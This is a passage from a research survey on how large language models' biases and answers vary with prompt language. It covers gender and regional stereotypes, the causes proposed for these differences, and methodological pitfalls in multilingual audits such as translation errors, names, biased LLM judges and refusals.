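*Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) reports that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3 all showed gender bias in all six languages tested, and were more likely to use words for personal qualities when describing men. The size of the bias depended on the language and the type of word. *From Language to Country to Valence* uses different, locally written texts in each of its four languages, so its comparisons don't isolate the effect of language.

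### The same stereotype in different models

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) found that the language with the largest gender gap also differs between models. They told each model that it had just hired "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to complete a personality questionnaire about them. The table shows how much more emotional the models rated women than men, in standard deviations. On this questionnaire, emotionality includes fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The last row shows the difference between women's and men's ratings of themselves in the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

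| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| People rating themselves | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

GPT-5.2's gap was largest in English and smallest in Korean, while Claude's was largest in Korean and smallest in English. DeepSeek's gap was largest in Japanese. The questionnaire, prompt and characteristic were the same each time, so the ranking of languages by gap size depends on the model.

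Choi and colleagues conclude that the American models exaggerate gender differences more when prompted in Asian languages, but this depends on comparing the models' gender gaps with those in people's self-ratings. GPT-5.2's gap was nearly twice as large in English as in Korean. Yet it was 1.8 times the human gap in English and 2.3 times in Korean, because South Korean men and women rated themselves as more alike. Averaged across GPT, Claude and Gemini, the models' gap was slightly larger in English than in any of the other three languages.

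The size of the gap measures how differently a model describes men and women, and the ratio measures how far its descriptions differ from local self-descriptions. The ratio is a weaker guide to unequal treatment, because an employer in Seoul could still harm an applicant by assuming that an average difference applies to them.

### Regional stereotypes in Chinese and English

Changing the prompt language doesn't always change which groups a model favours. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions on eight traits, such as friendliness, intelligence and ambition, using a scale of 1 to 5. They ran the main test in Chinese, then repeated the ratings in English.

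One model, GLM-5.2, gave considerably lower average ratings in English, by 0.47 points for warmth (traits such as friendliness) and 0.74 for competence (traits such as intelligence). But it still ranked the regions in a similar order, with a correlation between the two rankings of 0.75 for warmth and 0.83 for competence. The correlation was at least 0.75 on both measures for every model, and above 0.90 for competence in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

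This looks more like an overall shift in ratings between languages than a change in who is favoured. However, a stable ranking doesn't rule out an interaction. Suppose a model rates three regions 2, 3 and 4 in Chinese, and 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in English. The ranking is the same, but the gap between the highest and lowest regions is half as large in English.

The regional rankings may have been more stable across languages than the effects in the police-dispatch audit because the differences between regions were much larger. In Chinese, the highest- and lowest-rated regions were at least one point apart on every trait in every model, so small changes between languages would rarely move a region far in the rankings. Many of the dispatch effects were close to zero, so a small change can reverse their direction.

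Di and colleagues also had the models choose between two people who differed only by region, for example to fill a job or a university place. In many of these tests, one region's candidate won every comparison and another's won none. They repeated the trait ratings in English but not these choices, so a model that ranks regions similarly in both languages might still choose different candidates in each.

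## Why the prompt language changes the answer

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why a chat model answers the same question differently in another language. OpenAI has not disclosed what text it trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on, or exactly how it trained them, so outsiders can't check these explanations directly. They infer causes from the two models' answers or from experiments on open models, whose internal calculations they can inspect.

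| Proposed cause | Predicted effect of switching from English |
|---|---|
| Training text carries its speakers' views | Depends on the topic and on what those speakers think |
| Other languages have less training text | Less accurate answers, especially in languages with little text |
| Post-training was mostly in English | Less cautious answers, with no fixed direction across topics |
| Models work internally in something close to English | Less accurate answers, but similar opinions |
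| Tokenizers split other languages into more pieces | Higher costs and less accurate answers |

The second, fourth and fifth causes predict a general advantage for English. The other two can favour either language.

### Views in the training text

If a model absorbs the opinions in its training text, its answers in each language should resemble public opinion where that language is spoken. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, tested this with languages that are each spoken mostly in one country. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times each in Polish, Swedish and English. Public support for abortion in Poland is among the lowest in Europe, while support in Sweden is among the highest in the world.

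| Answers supporting abortion rights | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 22% | 32% |
| Swedish | 29% | 43% |
| English | 26% | 90% |

These shares come from the published counts. Walker and Timoneda's statistical model gives higher probabilities, such as 43% in Polish and 53% in Swedish for GPT-3.5. Such a model should roughly reproduce the raw shares, and this one doesn't, so the counts are a safer guide. The counts and the statistical model both show more support in Swedish than in Polish.

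The same pattern appeared when the models completed "The independence of Catalonia will be". GPT-3.5 opposed independence in 64 answers in Catalan and 169 in Spanish, and GPT-4 did so in 14 and 84. All 84 of GPT-4's opposing answers in Spanish left the decision to the Spanish government alone, which could be a description of Spanish law as easily as an opinion. Many of GPT-4's answers were identical, so 500 of them provide less evidence than 500 distinct answers would.

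Each topic had only one sentence per language, and the abortion sentences don't match exactly. The Polish one is about a woman who has already had an abortion, while the Swedish one ends with an extra word, "det" ("it"). Either difference could affect how a model completes the sentence.

Walker and Timoneda also had the models label Polish and Swedish translations of 377 tweets by members of the US Congress as left-wing, right-wing or neither. Both models chose left-wing labels more often in Swedish. But the Swedish prompt listed the left-wing labels first and the Polish prompt listed the right-wing ones first, so a preference for whichever labels come first, like the one Rozado found, could produce this result. It is also unclear why a model that had absorbed Swedish views would label American tweets left-wing more often, since a left-leaning reader might find them more right-wing.

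### Deaths in airstrikes

In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish targets. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the group attacked. The estimates were 34% lower on average in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny the attack or describe a different event in Hebrew and Turkish. A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten airstrikes from each conflict, found differences in the same direction.

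The choice of conflicts helps rule out the amount of text in each language as the explanation. In both conflicts, estimates were higher in the language of the attacked group, but Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish. If more text raised or lowered the estimates, the two conflicts should have shown opposite patterns.

Steinert and Kazenwadel found that Arabic news reports gave death tolls close to those in an international database, while GPT-3.5's estimates in Arabic were much higher, so the model wasn't simply repeating local news reports. They suggest that it couldn't match a little-known airstrike to its death toll and used numbers from deadlier, more famous attacks or from running totals. Arabic text would contain many such numbers. In Turkish, they found a news report with a death toll for only one of the 50 airstrikes, which may explain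 why GPT-3.5 so often described other events, such as the killing of 13 Turkish captives in a cave in 2021, which came up repeatedly.

In this explanation, GPT-3.5 gets the number wrong because it has little information about the event, and the text in each language influences whether the number is too high or too low. Steinert and Kazenwadel could not search Hebrew or Kurdish news, so they couldn't compare coverage on both sides of either conflict.

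### Changing the training text

The strongest evidence that training text changes a model's answers comes from an experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues, reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on news written or coordinated by the Chinese state. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. If the extra training had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

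Commercial models were probably trained on text from Chinese state-coordinated media. In CulturaX, a large public collection of web text for training language models, Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million Chinese documents to such media. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time.

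Nine people compared commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions without knowing which language each prompt was in. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Fortune* that researchers found GPT-4o and Claude Opus, among other models, to be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese.

Waight and colleagues found a related pattern across 37 countries. The less free a country's media, the more favourable to its government the answers were in its own language compared with English. In Good Authority, they acknowledge that none of their studies alone could prove the cause. The Llama experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much of the difference in GPT-4o's answers comes from it.

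The company that builds a model could also be responsible for the difference, since it chooses both the training text and the rules for sensitive topics. But in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English, whether or not a Chinese company built them. This is some evidence against that explanation, because a shared source of text explains the pattern more easily than 11 separate company policies.

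*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three models' answers about the war in Ukraine also varied by language, in ways that resembled public opinion, votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. The study did not trace these differences to particular training text.

### Cultural differences between English and Chinese

Language may also affect answers to non-political questions. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study by Lu, Song and Zhang of two models, GPT from OpenAI and ERNIE from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models' answers put more weight on belonging to a group and the context of someone's behaviour in Chinese, and on the individual and formal logic in English. Given a choice of insurance slogans, GPT preferred "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace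 of mind" in English.

The models' English answers also moved towards the Chinese pattern when the prompt told them to take the role of a Chinese person, so they can produce these answers without any Chinese text in the prompt. The prompt language may affect answers partly by signalling who is asking, much as a name does, and partly by drawing on different training text.

*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025) disputes the result and argues that such tendencies may be artefacts of the test. The political findings are better supported, because when Waight and colleagues changed the training text, the answers changed.

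### Less text in other languages

A model trained on little text in a language should have less knowledge in that language and make more mistakes. The training text for Meta's Llama 2, for example, was 89.7% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. Of its two trillion tokens, about 1.8 trillion were English and about 2.6 billion were Chinese, which was still enough for the model to use Chinese.

GPT-3.5's health answers, which were best in English and worst in Hindi, fit this explanation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) fits it too. Researchers cut off models' written reasoning partway through maths problems in 11 languages. The models could often already give the right answer in languages with plenty of training text, but less often in languages with little.

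The amount of text in each language explains only part of the difference. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the English share of the text from 90% to 20%. At 20%, all five languages had equal amounts of text, yet the models still did better in English. At 90%, each of the other languages made up only 2.5% of the text, but the models learned to predict Arabic fairly well. Some of what a model learns in one language evidently helps it in another.

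The scarcity of Dutch training text also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 approved so many more of Huijzer and Chen's requests in Dutch. It might make the model worse at distinguishing strong requests from weak ones, but that alone doesn't determine whether the model would approve more requests or fewer.

### Post-training mostly in English

If developers do most post-training in English, that training should change English answers the most. GPT-4's answers about abortion fit this prediction. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, support for abortion rights rose by 64 percentage points in English, compared with 10 in Polish and 13 in Swedish.

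Walker and Timoneda conclude that only OpenAI's filtering, by which they mean mainly post-training, can explain the increase. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and training text, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of post-training. In the tweet test, GPT-4 chose left-wing labels less often than GPT-3.5 in both languages, so it did not become more liberal on every task.

Liu and colleagues' university scores provide some further support. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, favouritism towards American universities in English almost disappeared, while favouritism towards Chinese universities in Chinese shrank much less. We would expect this if OpenAI had mainly corrected the English answers, although a change in the training text could have had the same effect.

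The explanation is harder to test on race and gender gaps. If English post-training makes a model treat groups more equally, gaps should be smaller in English. Huijzer and Chen's results for GPT-3.5 fit this, since the model's preference for women and African Americans was larger in Dutch. But if post-training overcorrects, as Gaebler and colleagues suspect, that preference should be larger in English. Unless researchers specify in advance what post-training teaches, almost any result could count as support. A better test would be to repeat OpenAI's before-and-after comparison in several languages.

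### Representations close to English

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and changes the vector in a series of steps called layers. After the last layer, it compares the vector with one for every token in its vocabulary. If h is the final vector and u(t) is the vector for token t, then:

probability of t = exp(u(t) · h) ÷ sum of exp(u(s) · h) over all tokens s

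The dot product u(t) · h is larger when the two vectors point in similar directions. Researchers can apply the same formula after an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. They call this method the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama 2. In one task, they showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower), and had it supply the Chinese. The largest version of the model has 80 layers, and its translations into Chinese went through three phases:

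- **Layers 1 to 40:** no word stood out.
- **Layers 41 to 70:** the English word, such as "flower", was more likely than the Chinese one.
- **Layers 71 to 80:** the Chinese word took over.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words because the model learned mostly from English. They reject the idea that it translates everything into English and then back, because most of the information in the middle layers has nothing to do with choosing the next word. They measured how closely the vectors in those layers lined up with the vectors for words, on a scale where an average word scores 100%. The middle layers scored only about 20%.

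*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the test to whole sentences and four newer open models. When Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English, wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent of a word appeared in earlier layers for 71% of words. The figure was 41% for Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages. English equivalents appeared more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical words such as "the".

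They also pushed the models' sentences towards a topic, such as animals, by calculating the difference between the internal vectors for sentences about the topic and those for other sentences, then adding it to the model's vectors as it wrote. Differences calculated from English sentences generally worked better than those from sentences in the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens alone because it shows that English-based representations can change what the model writes in other languages.

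However, a model can develop representations shared across languages without English. Harrasse and colleagues trained one model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, and its middle layers developed features that responded to the same meaning in all four. In their other models, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text increased. Models therefore seem to develop shared features whenever they learn several languages, and the mix of training text affects how close those features are to English.

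*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that telling a model to think in English doesn't always improve its answers, which suggests that English-like representations may not be the main reason for weaker answers. Models also differ in the language they use for written reasoning. In *HealMed* (2026), one medical model reasoned mostly in Japanese about Japanese questions but in English about Thai ones, though researchers could see its reasoning for only seven Thai questions.

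This cause can't account for the differences in opinion. A model that translated every question into English, answered it and translated the answer back would take the same position on abortion in Polish and Swedish. Some information about the language must therefore remain in the shared middle layers, which is consistent with Wendler and colleagues' account. Waight and colleagues' experiment also suggests that processing is partly shared across languages. Training Llama 2 on Chinese state media made its answers in other languages more favourable to the Chinese government too, most of all in languages with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

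### Splitting words into tokens

A tokenizer divides text into tokens before a model reads it. Developers usually build one by finding the character sequences that occur most often in a large body of text. If most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages are more often split into fragments. Wendler and colleagues started with words that were single tokens in both English and Chinese in Llama 2. Among the translations they used, only 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian were single tokens.

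In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues compared texts with the same meaning across languages. According to *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), they found that some languages need far more tokens than others, which affects price, speed and how much text a model can handle at once (its context window). If a document takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in another language, processing it at GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch price would cost 0.2 cents in English and 0.6 cents in the other. The longer version would also take up three times as much of the context window. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found such unequal costs across more than 20 languages.

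Splitting words can also make a model less accurate. Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of text in all five languages, but it still broke many Arabic words into small pieces. The models' first few layers had to reassemble these words before later layers could work on their meaning. Harrasse and colleagues think this partly explains why the models did worse in Arabic, along with weaker signals in the last layers, where a model turns meaning back into a particular language.

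They used only one tokenizer, so they couldn't measure how much accuracy a better one would recover. Their models were also tiny compared with GPT-4. Counting tokens wouldn't measure this either. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for comparing tokenizers, includes measures of how unequally they treat languages, but its developers note that these don't directly measure a model's ability in each language.

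## Problems in comparing results across languages

A difference between two languages may come from the audit instead of the model, and the audit may also hide a real difference. Translation may slightly change the question, or the names in the prompt may signal something different in another country. The judge may score one language more generously, or the model may give more unusable answers in one of them.

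### What translation changes

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) provides the most detailed check of a machine-translated bias test. It used Google Translate to translate 362 English test items into seven other languages. Each item has one ending that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. A language model checked nearly 2,500 of the translations and rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast between the two endings, 30% as partly preserving it and about 1% as losing it.

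Some translations changed the meaning. The name "Ebony" became the word for ebony wood, and "African American" became "African". Korean had the fewest faithful translations (55%), mostly because the translator used different levels of politeness in the two endings. A model might then choose an ending for its tone, and the auditor would mistake the choice for agreement or disagreement with the stereotype. Translation can also make a question harder. In the fill-in-the-blank items, "BLANK" often became a word meaning "empty", so the model had to infer that it marked a gap.

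Even an accurate translation may not resemble what people write. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared English texts translated into Spanish, Japanese and Chinese with texts by native speakers, and found that the translations were more neutral in politeness. An audit that uses translated prompts could therefore miss how a model treats users who are very polite or very blunt.

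Government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere met similar problems when they tested two models in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the tests. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. For Cantonese, the machine translator kept switching into Mandarin and adding simplified characters, so a native speaker had to edit its output heavily.

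The participants concluded that literal translation isn't enough, because names, places and cultural references may also need to change. The standard for a good answer may need to change as well. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land", which expired in Canada in 2016. An answer that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would have been acceptable, but an auditor who applied another country's rules would have counted it as a failure.

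### How much translation errors matter

Kumar scored ten open models by the probability they assigned to each ending. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and between 0.505 and 0.528 in the other languages, and every model scored highest in English.

Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into another language and back, to measure how much scores change when the language stays the same. This provides a baseline for the translated items. Hindi, Korean and Swahili scores fell clearly further than those for reworded English, but Spanish scores did not. Translation errors explained little of the extra drop, which was 0.020 with all translations and 0.018 with only the faithful ones, counting each English item once.

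The lower scores don't show that the models were fairer in other languages. If the models' stereotypes were the same as in English but weaker, items that scored high in English should also have scored relatively high in translation. But the correlation between English and translated scores was only 0.23, compared with 0.48 between English and reworded English. In most languages, the scores for individual items were also about as far from 0.5 as in English.

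Suppose a model scores 0.7 and 0.6 on two items in English, and 0.3 and 0.7 on the same items in another language. The average falls from 0.65 to 0.5, which looks neutral, although both scores in the second language are far from neutral, in opposite directions. Kumar could not tell whether the models' stereotypes differed between languages or the translated items tested something different.

Psychologists say a test has "measurement invariance" when it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups or languages. Without it, a difference in scores is hard to interpret. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) checked how much results from a political questionnaire depend on its wording. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and two other models in English, Spanish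 and French. They then tried independent translations, reworded statements and a different questionnaire.

Differences between languages remained throughout, but some shifts changed in size and occasionally in direction. Switching from English to Spanish or French also changed how the five models ranked on a political scale, reversing the order of four or five of the ten pairs. Some of those pairs were nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to reverse them.

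Other researchers have also found that translation errors don't explain their results. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examines advice about personal relationships. When the researchers used only prompts that were almost unchanged after being translated into the other language and back, 59 of 60 differences between languages kept the same direction. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) estimates that translation shifted moral judgments by less than 0.025 standard deviations, while the language effects exceeded 1.6 standard deviations.

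These checks are more convincing for large differences than for small ones. Translating a prompt back into English also can't reveal every problem. For example, an oddly formal Korean prompt may lose its formality in the English translation.

Repeating the same prompts doesn't show whether a difference between languages comes from a poor translation. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), switching a workplace questionnaire between Lithuanian and English moved average answers by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between identical runs. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a poor translation would skew the answers the same way in every run.

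### Machine translation, human checking or local writing

| How the auditor gets the prompts | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Cheap, with the same intended content in every language | Errors in meaning and politeness |
| Translation checked by native speakers | Catches most of these errors | The situation may still seem foreign |
| Prompts written locally | Natural wording and realistic situations | The content differs as well as the language |

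In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud acknowledge that translating with DeepL inevitably changed some meanings. Checked translations are better for testing the effect of language, especially if a second translator works independently and the results agree. Locally written prompts are better for learning how a model treats a language's speakers, but differences between languages could then come from the prompts' subject matter.

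### Grammar that reveals gender

A prompt that is gender-neutral in English may reveal the user's gender in translation. Men and women both write "I am tired" in English, but in Spanish a man writes "estoy cansado" and a woman "estoy cansada". Many French adjectives work the same way.

A gender gap can look larger in Spanish than in English if the Spanish prompt signals gender more strongly. For example, an English prompt may signal gender only through a name, while the Spanish version repeats the signal in several adjectives. Models often respond more to a stated identity than to a name, so the gap could grow even if the model were no more biased in Spanish.

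A language's grammar can also erase the gender difference an item is meant to test. Some of Kumar's items had two endings that differed only in "he" or "she". Swahili doesn't mark gender in its pronouns, and Spanish speakers often leave the pronoun out, so some translated pairs became identical. Each of these items would have scored exactly 0.5 regardless of the model's bias, making the model look less biased. Kumar found 37 such translations, including 14 in Swahili and 13 in Spanish, and removed them.

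*From Language to Country to Valence*, the November 2026 audit of six models in English, Spanish, French and German, deals with the problem by leaving two linked blanks. If a Spanish sentence begins "Ella es" ("She is") and the model has to choose an occupation, grammar favours *ingeniera*, the feminine form of "engineer", over *ingeniero*. The auditor would learn only that the model knows Spanish grammar. The researchers therefore removed both the subject and the occupation:

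"\_\_\_\_ trabaja como \_\_\_\_ en una empresa de tecnología" ("\_\_\_\_ works as \_\_\_\_ at a technology company")

The model chose between *Él* with *ingeniero* and *Ella* with *ingeniera*. Both pairs are grammatical, so grammar no longer favors either answer. The researchers also varied which pair came first.

### Why local texts don't isolate the effect of language

The same audit used 12,000 posts from the discussion site Reddit, 3,000 in each language. The researchers translated only the search terms, so the posts kept their original wording. They used a post only if three native speakers agreed on which stereotype it contained and whether it was positive or negative.

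Each model answered every item ten times, choosing between the stereotyped option and the alternative. The score measures how far the choices were from an even split:

score = |number of stereotyped choices − 5| ÷ 5

A five–five split scores 0, and ten identical choices score 1, whether or not they fit the stereotype. The table gives the averages across the six models.

| Topic | English | French | Spanish | German |
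|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.247 | 0.250 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| Race | 0.245 | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.323 |
| Religion | 0.257 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.350 |

The English scores are the lowest, but ten tosses of a fair coin would score 0.246 on average, because they rarely give exactly five heads and five tails. GPT-4o's gender scores were lower than that, at 0.18 in English and 0.23 in Spanish. Varying the order of the options might explain this, because a model that always chose the first option would split its choices almost evenly and score near 0, however biased it was in other settings.

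The posts also differed in the communities they came from. Within English, posts from Australian communities averaged 0.279 and posts from Canadian ones 0.220. This gap of 0.059 is larger than the gap of 0.034 between English and French across all topics, so choosing different communities could have changed the ranking of languages.

The mix of positive and negative stereotypes is another possible cause. The researchers made half of the English gender posts positive and half negative, but set no such quota in the other languages. In English, negative posts scored 0.293 and positive ones 0.200. If all the German gender posts were negative and scored the same as the negative English ones, the German average would be 0.293, above the observed 0.285. The mix alone could therefore explain the difference between English and German, but not all of the difference between English and Spanish.

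### Names that signal different things

Jean is usually a man's name in France and a woman's name in the United States. An auditor who used it as a woman's name in both English and French prompts could find a gender gap in English and none in French only because the name didn't signal a woman in French.

Much of the gender signal in names can be lost, as a test of Chinese names shows. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, which spells Chinese in Latin letters. They deliberately included a large share of names used by both men and women. Always guessing a name's more common gender would be right about 80% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 92% of the names.

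Different Chinese characters can share one Pinyin spelling, so a name may signal gender clearly in a Chinese prompt and hardly at all in an English one. A larger gender gap in Chinese could then reflect a clearer signal rather than stronger bias.

An auditor can keep the same names in every language or use local ones. Emily and Lakisha both sound foreign in a Dutch prompt, and a model might respond to that more than to race. The participants in the joint exercise also warn that leaving English names in translated prompts mixes languages and makes the test less effective. Local names avoid these problems but may differ in popularity or in the age or social class they suggest.

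Bertrand and Mullainathan asked local people what a name signals, and auditors need to take the same precaution in every country. They can also check in each prompt language that the model recognizes the signal, as Gaebler and colleagues did in English, and run a version of the prompt that states the person's gender or race. If the gaps are similar across languages when gender or race is stated but differ when only names are used, the names are the likely cause of the difference.

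### Judges that score some languages higher

When a language model scores the outputs, differences in how it treats each language can affect the results. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with answers professionally translated into 23 languages. Four chat models rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four reward models, which developers train to score answers and often use in post-training, also scored them. The content was the same in every language, so the average scores should have been the same too.

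| Language | Chat models as judges (1 to 5) | Reward models (standardized score) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.71 | 0.22 |
| Greek | 3.51 | 0.54 |
| Hebrew | 3.44 | 0.29 |
| English | 3.25 | −0.54 |
| French | 3.23 | −0.30 |
| Italian | 3.20 | −0.07 |

Reward models and chat models used as judges both gave high scores to Hindi and Hebrew. The reward models scored English lowest of the 23 languages, and the chat models scored it near the bottom. The judges tended to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern, with gaps of about 0.6 points between the languages it scored highest and lowest.

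Zhou and colleagues also translated the chat models' scoring instructions, so the wording may explain part of the difference. It can't explain the reward models' scores, because those models received no instructions. The judges tended to give higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable to them, but predictability didn't account for the whole effect.

Suppose a judge gives a model's English answers an average of 4.0 and its Hindi answers 3.9. English seems to lead by only 0.1. If the judge adds 0.3 points to anything in Hindi, the correct calculation is:

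- **Corrected Hindi score:** 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6
- **Corrected gap:** 4.0 − 3.6 = 0.4

The judge's scoring of Hindi is too high, which hides three-quarters of English's lead. If the raw Hindi score had been 4.1, Hindi would have appeared slightly better than English, even though English would actually have been 0.2 points ahead.

A constant shift like this distorts comparisons between languages but not the gap between demographic groups. Adding 0.3 to every Hindi score, for example, leaves the difference between men's and women's scores unchanged. In practice the shift varies from one answer to another, and it can shrink near the top of the scale, because an answer that deserves 4.9 out of 5 can't gain 0.3 points. The estimated language-by-group interaction may therefore also be wrong.

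Developers usually test a judge by checking whether it prefers the better of two answers in the same language. This doesn't reveal whether the judge scores answers higher in one language than in another, because adding 0.3 to both scores doesn't change which is higher. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, judges that passed this check could still accept far more answers in one language than in another when they used the same cutoff for all languages. Subtracting each language's average shift reduced the largest difference between languages in the reward models' acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points on average. Some of the remaining difference arose because scores were more spread out in some languages and because the shift varied from answer to answer.

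An auditor has to estimate how much the language itself shifts scores by comparing answers with identical content in each language. Subtracting each language's average score on the outputs under test would make all the languages look equal, even if the model answered better in English.

### Model judges compared with people

In the joint exercise, the participating institutes had a model decide whether each answer was acceptable, then checked its decisions by having speakers of each language judge the same answers. The model and the speakers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

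The most common error was that the model judge accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. This error makes the tested model look safer than it is. If such answers are more common in one language, the model will look safer in that language, relative to the others, than it really is.

The disagreement rates don't show how much the averages would change, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Some languages had only part of the prompts, and most had few annotators, who sometimes changed their minds about borderline answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends testing several judges and several wordings of their instructions, and sending borderline answers to people.

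Simpler automatic measures have similar problems. Ibrahim (2025), in *Generative AI*, compared automatic scores for emotional tone with the opinions of people who spoke both English and Arabic. The scores did not match these opinions well on politically sensitive topics, so readers may not notice a difference in tone that software measures.

### Refusals and misread answers

Models often give more refusals and unusable answers in some languages than in others. In *Location Not Found* (2026), which tests whether models assume that a question is about the United States, the share of replies with no usable answer ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew. If a model gave the American answer in 40% of its usable replies in both languages, those answers would make up 35.5% of all replies in English and 28.9% in Hebrew. The model would look less biased in Hebrew only because it gave fewer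 usable answers.

Leaving out missing answers can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 loan requests in both English and Spanish. In English it rejects the other 40, but in Spanish it rejects 20 and refuses to answer 20. If the refusals are left out, the Spanish approval rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%, so the model seems to favour Spanish by 15 points even though it approved the same number of requests in each language.

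Pipal and colleagues measured this kind of error in a different task, guessing the race of North Carolina voters from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable answer for only about half of the voters, and the missing answers were disproportionately for older Black voters. Leaving these people out made the Black voters in the data look too young. White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but the estimate from Claude's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error from missing answers, but mislabelled voters still distorted the result.

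An auditor who can't recover unreadable answers can calculate the lowest and highest possible pass rates. If a model passes 70% of the tests with readable answers, and 15% of all answers are unreadable, its true pass rate is between 59.5% (if all the unreadable answers would fail) and 74.5% (if all would pass).

Such a range can be as wide as the difference between two languages. Buscemi, Lothritz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated and Augmented Evaluation of Bias in LLMs*, tested four models in six languages. The average pass rate was 75.6% in English and 61.1% in Luxembourgish. They discarded answers that their software couldn't process, and these made up more than a tenth of the answers in 14.3% of the combinations of topic and language. They also used GPT-4o to translate the prompts while testing it as one of the four models, which they acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

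Software can also misread an answer. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), GPT-5 sometimes declined to rate a behaviour for a particular society but offered a general estimate. A program that looked for any number would have recorded that estimate as its rating for that society. The researchers had saved the original replies, so they could correct the data.

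Misreading the test data can be just as serious. In one public version of StereoSet, a widely used bias dataset, the label 0 marks the ending that goes against the stereotype, but researchers can easily assume the reverse. When Kumar deliberately reintroduced this mistake and a similar one in another dataset, the English results seemed to lean slightly against stereotypes, and none of the differences between languages remained statistically significant.

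### Changing only the language of the reply

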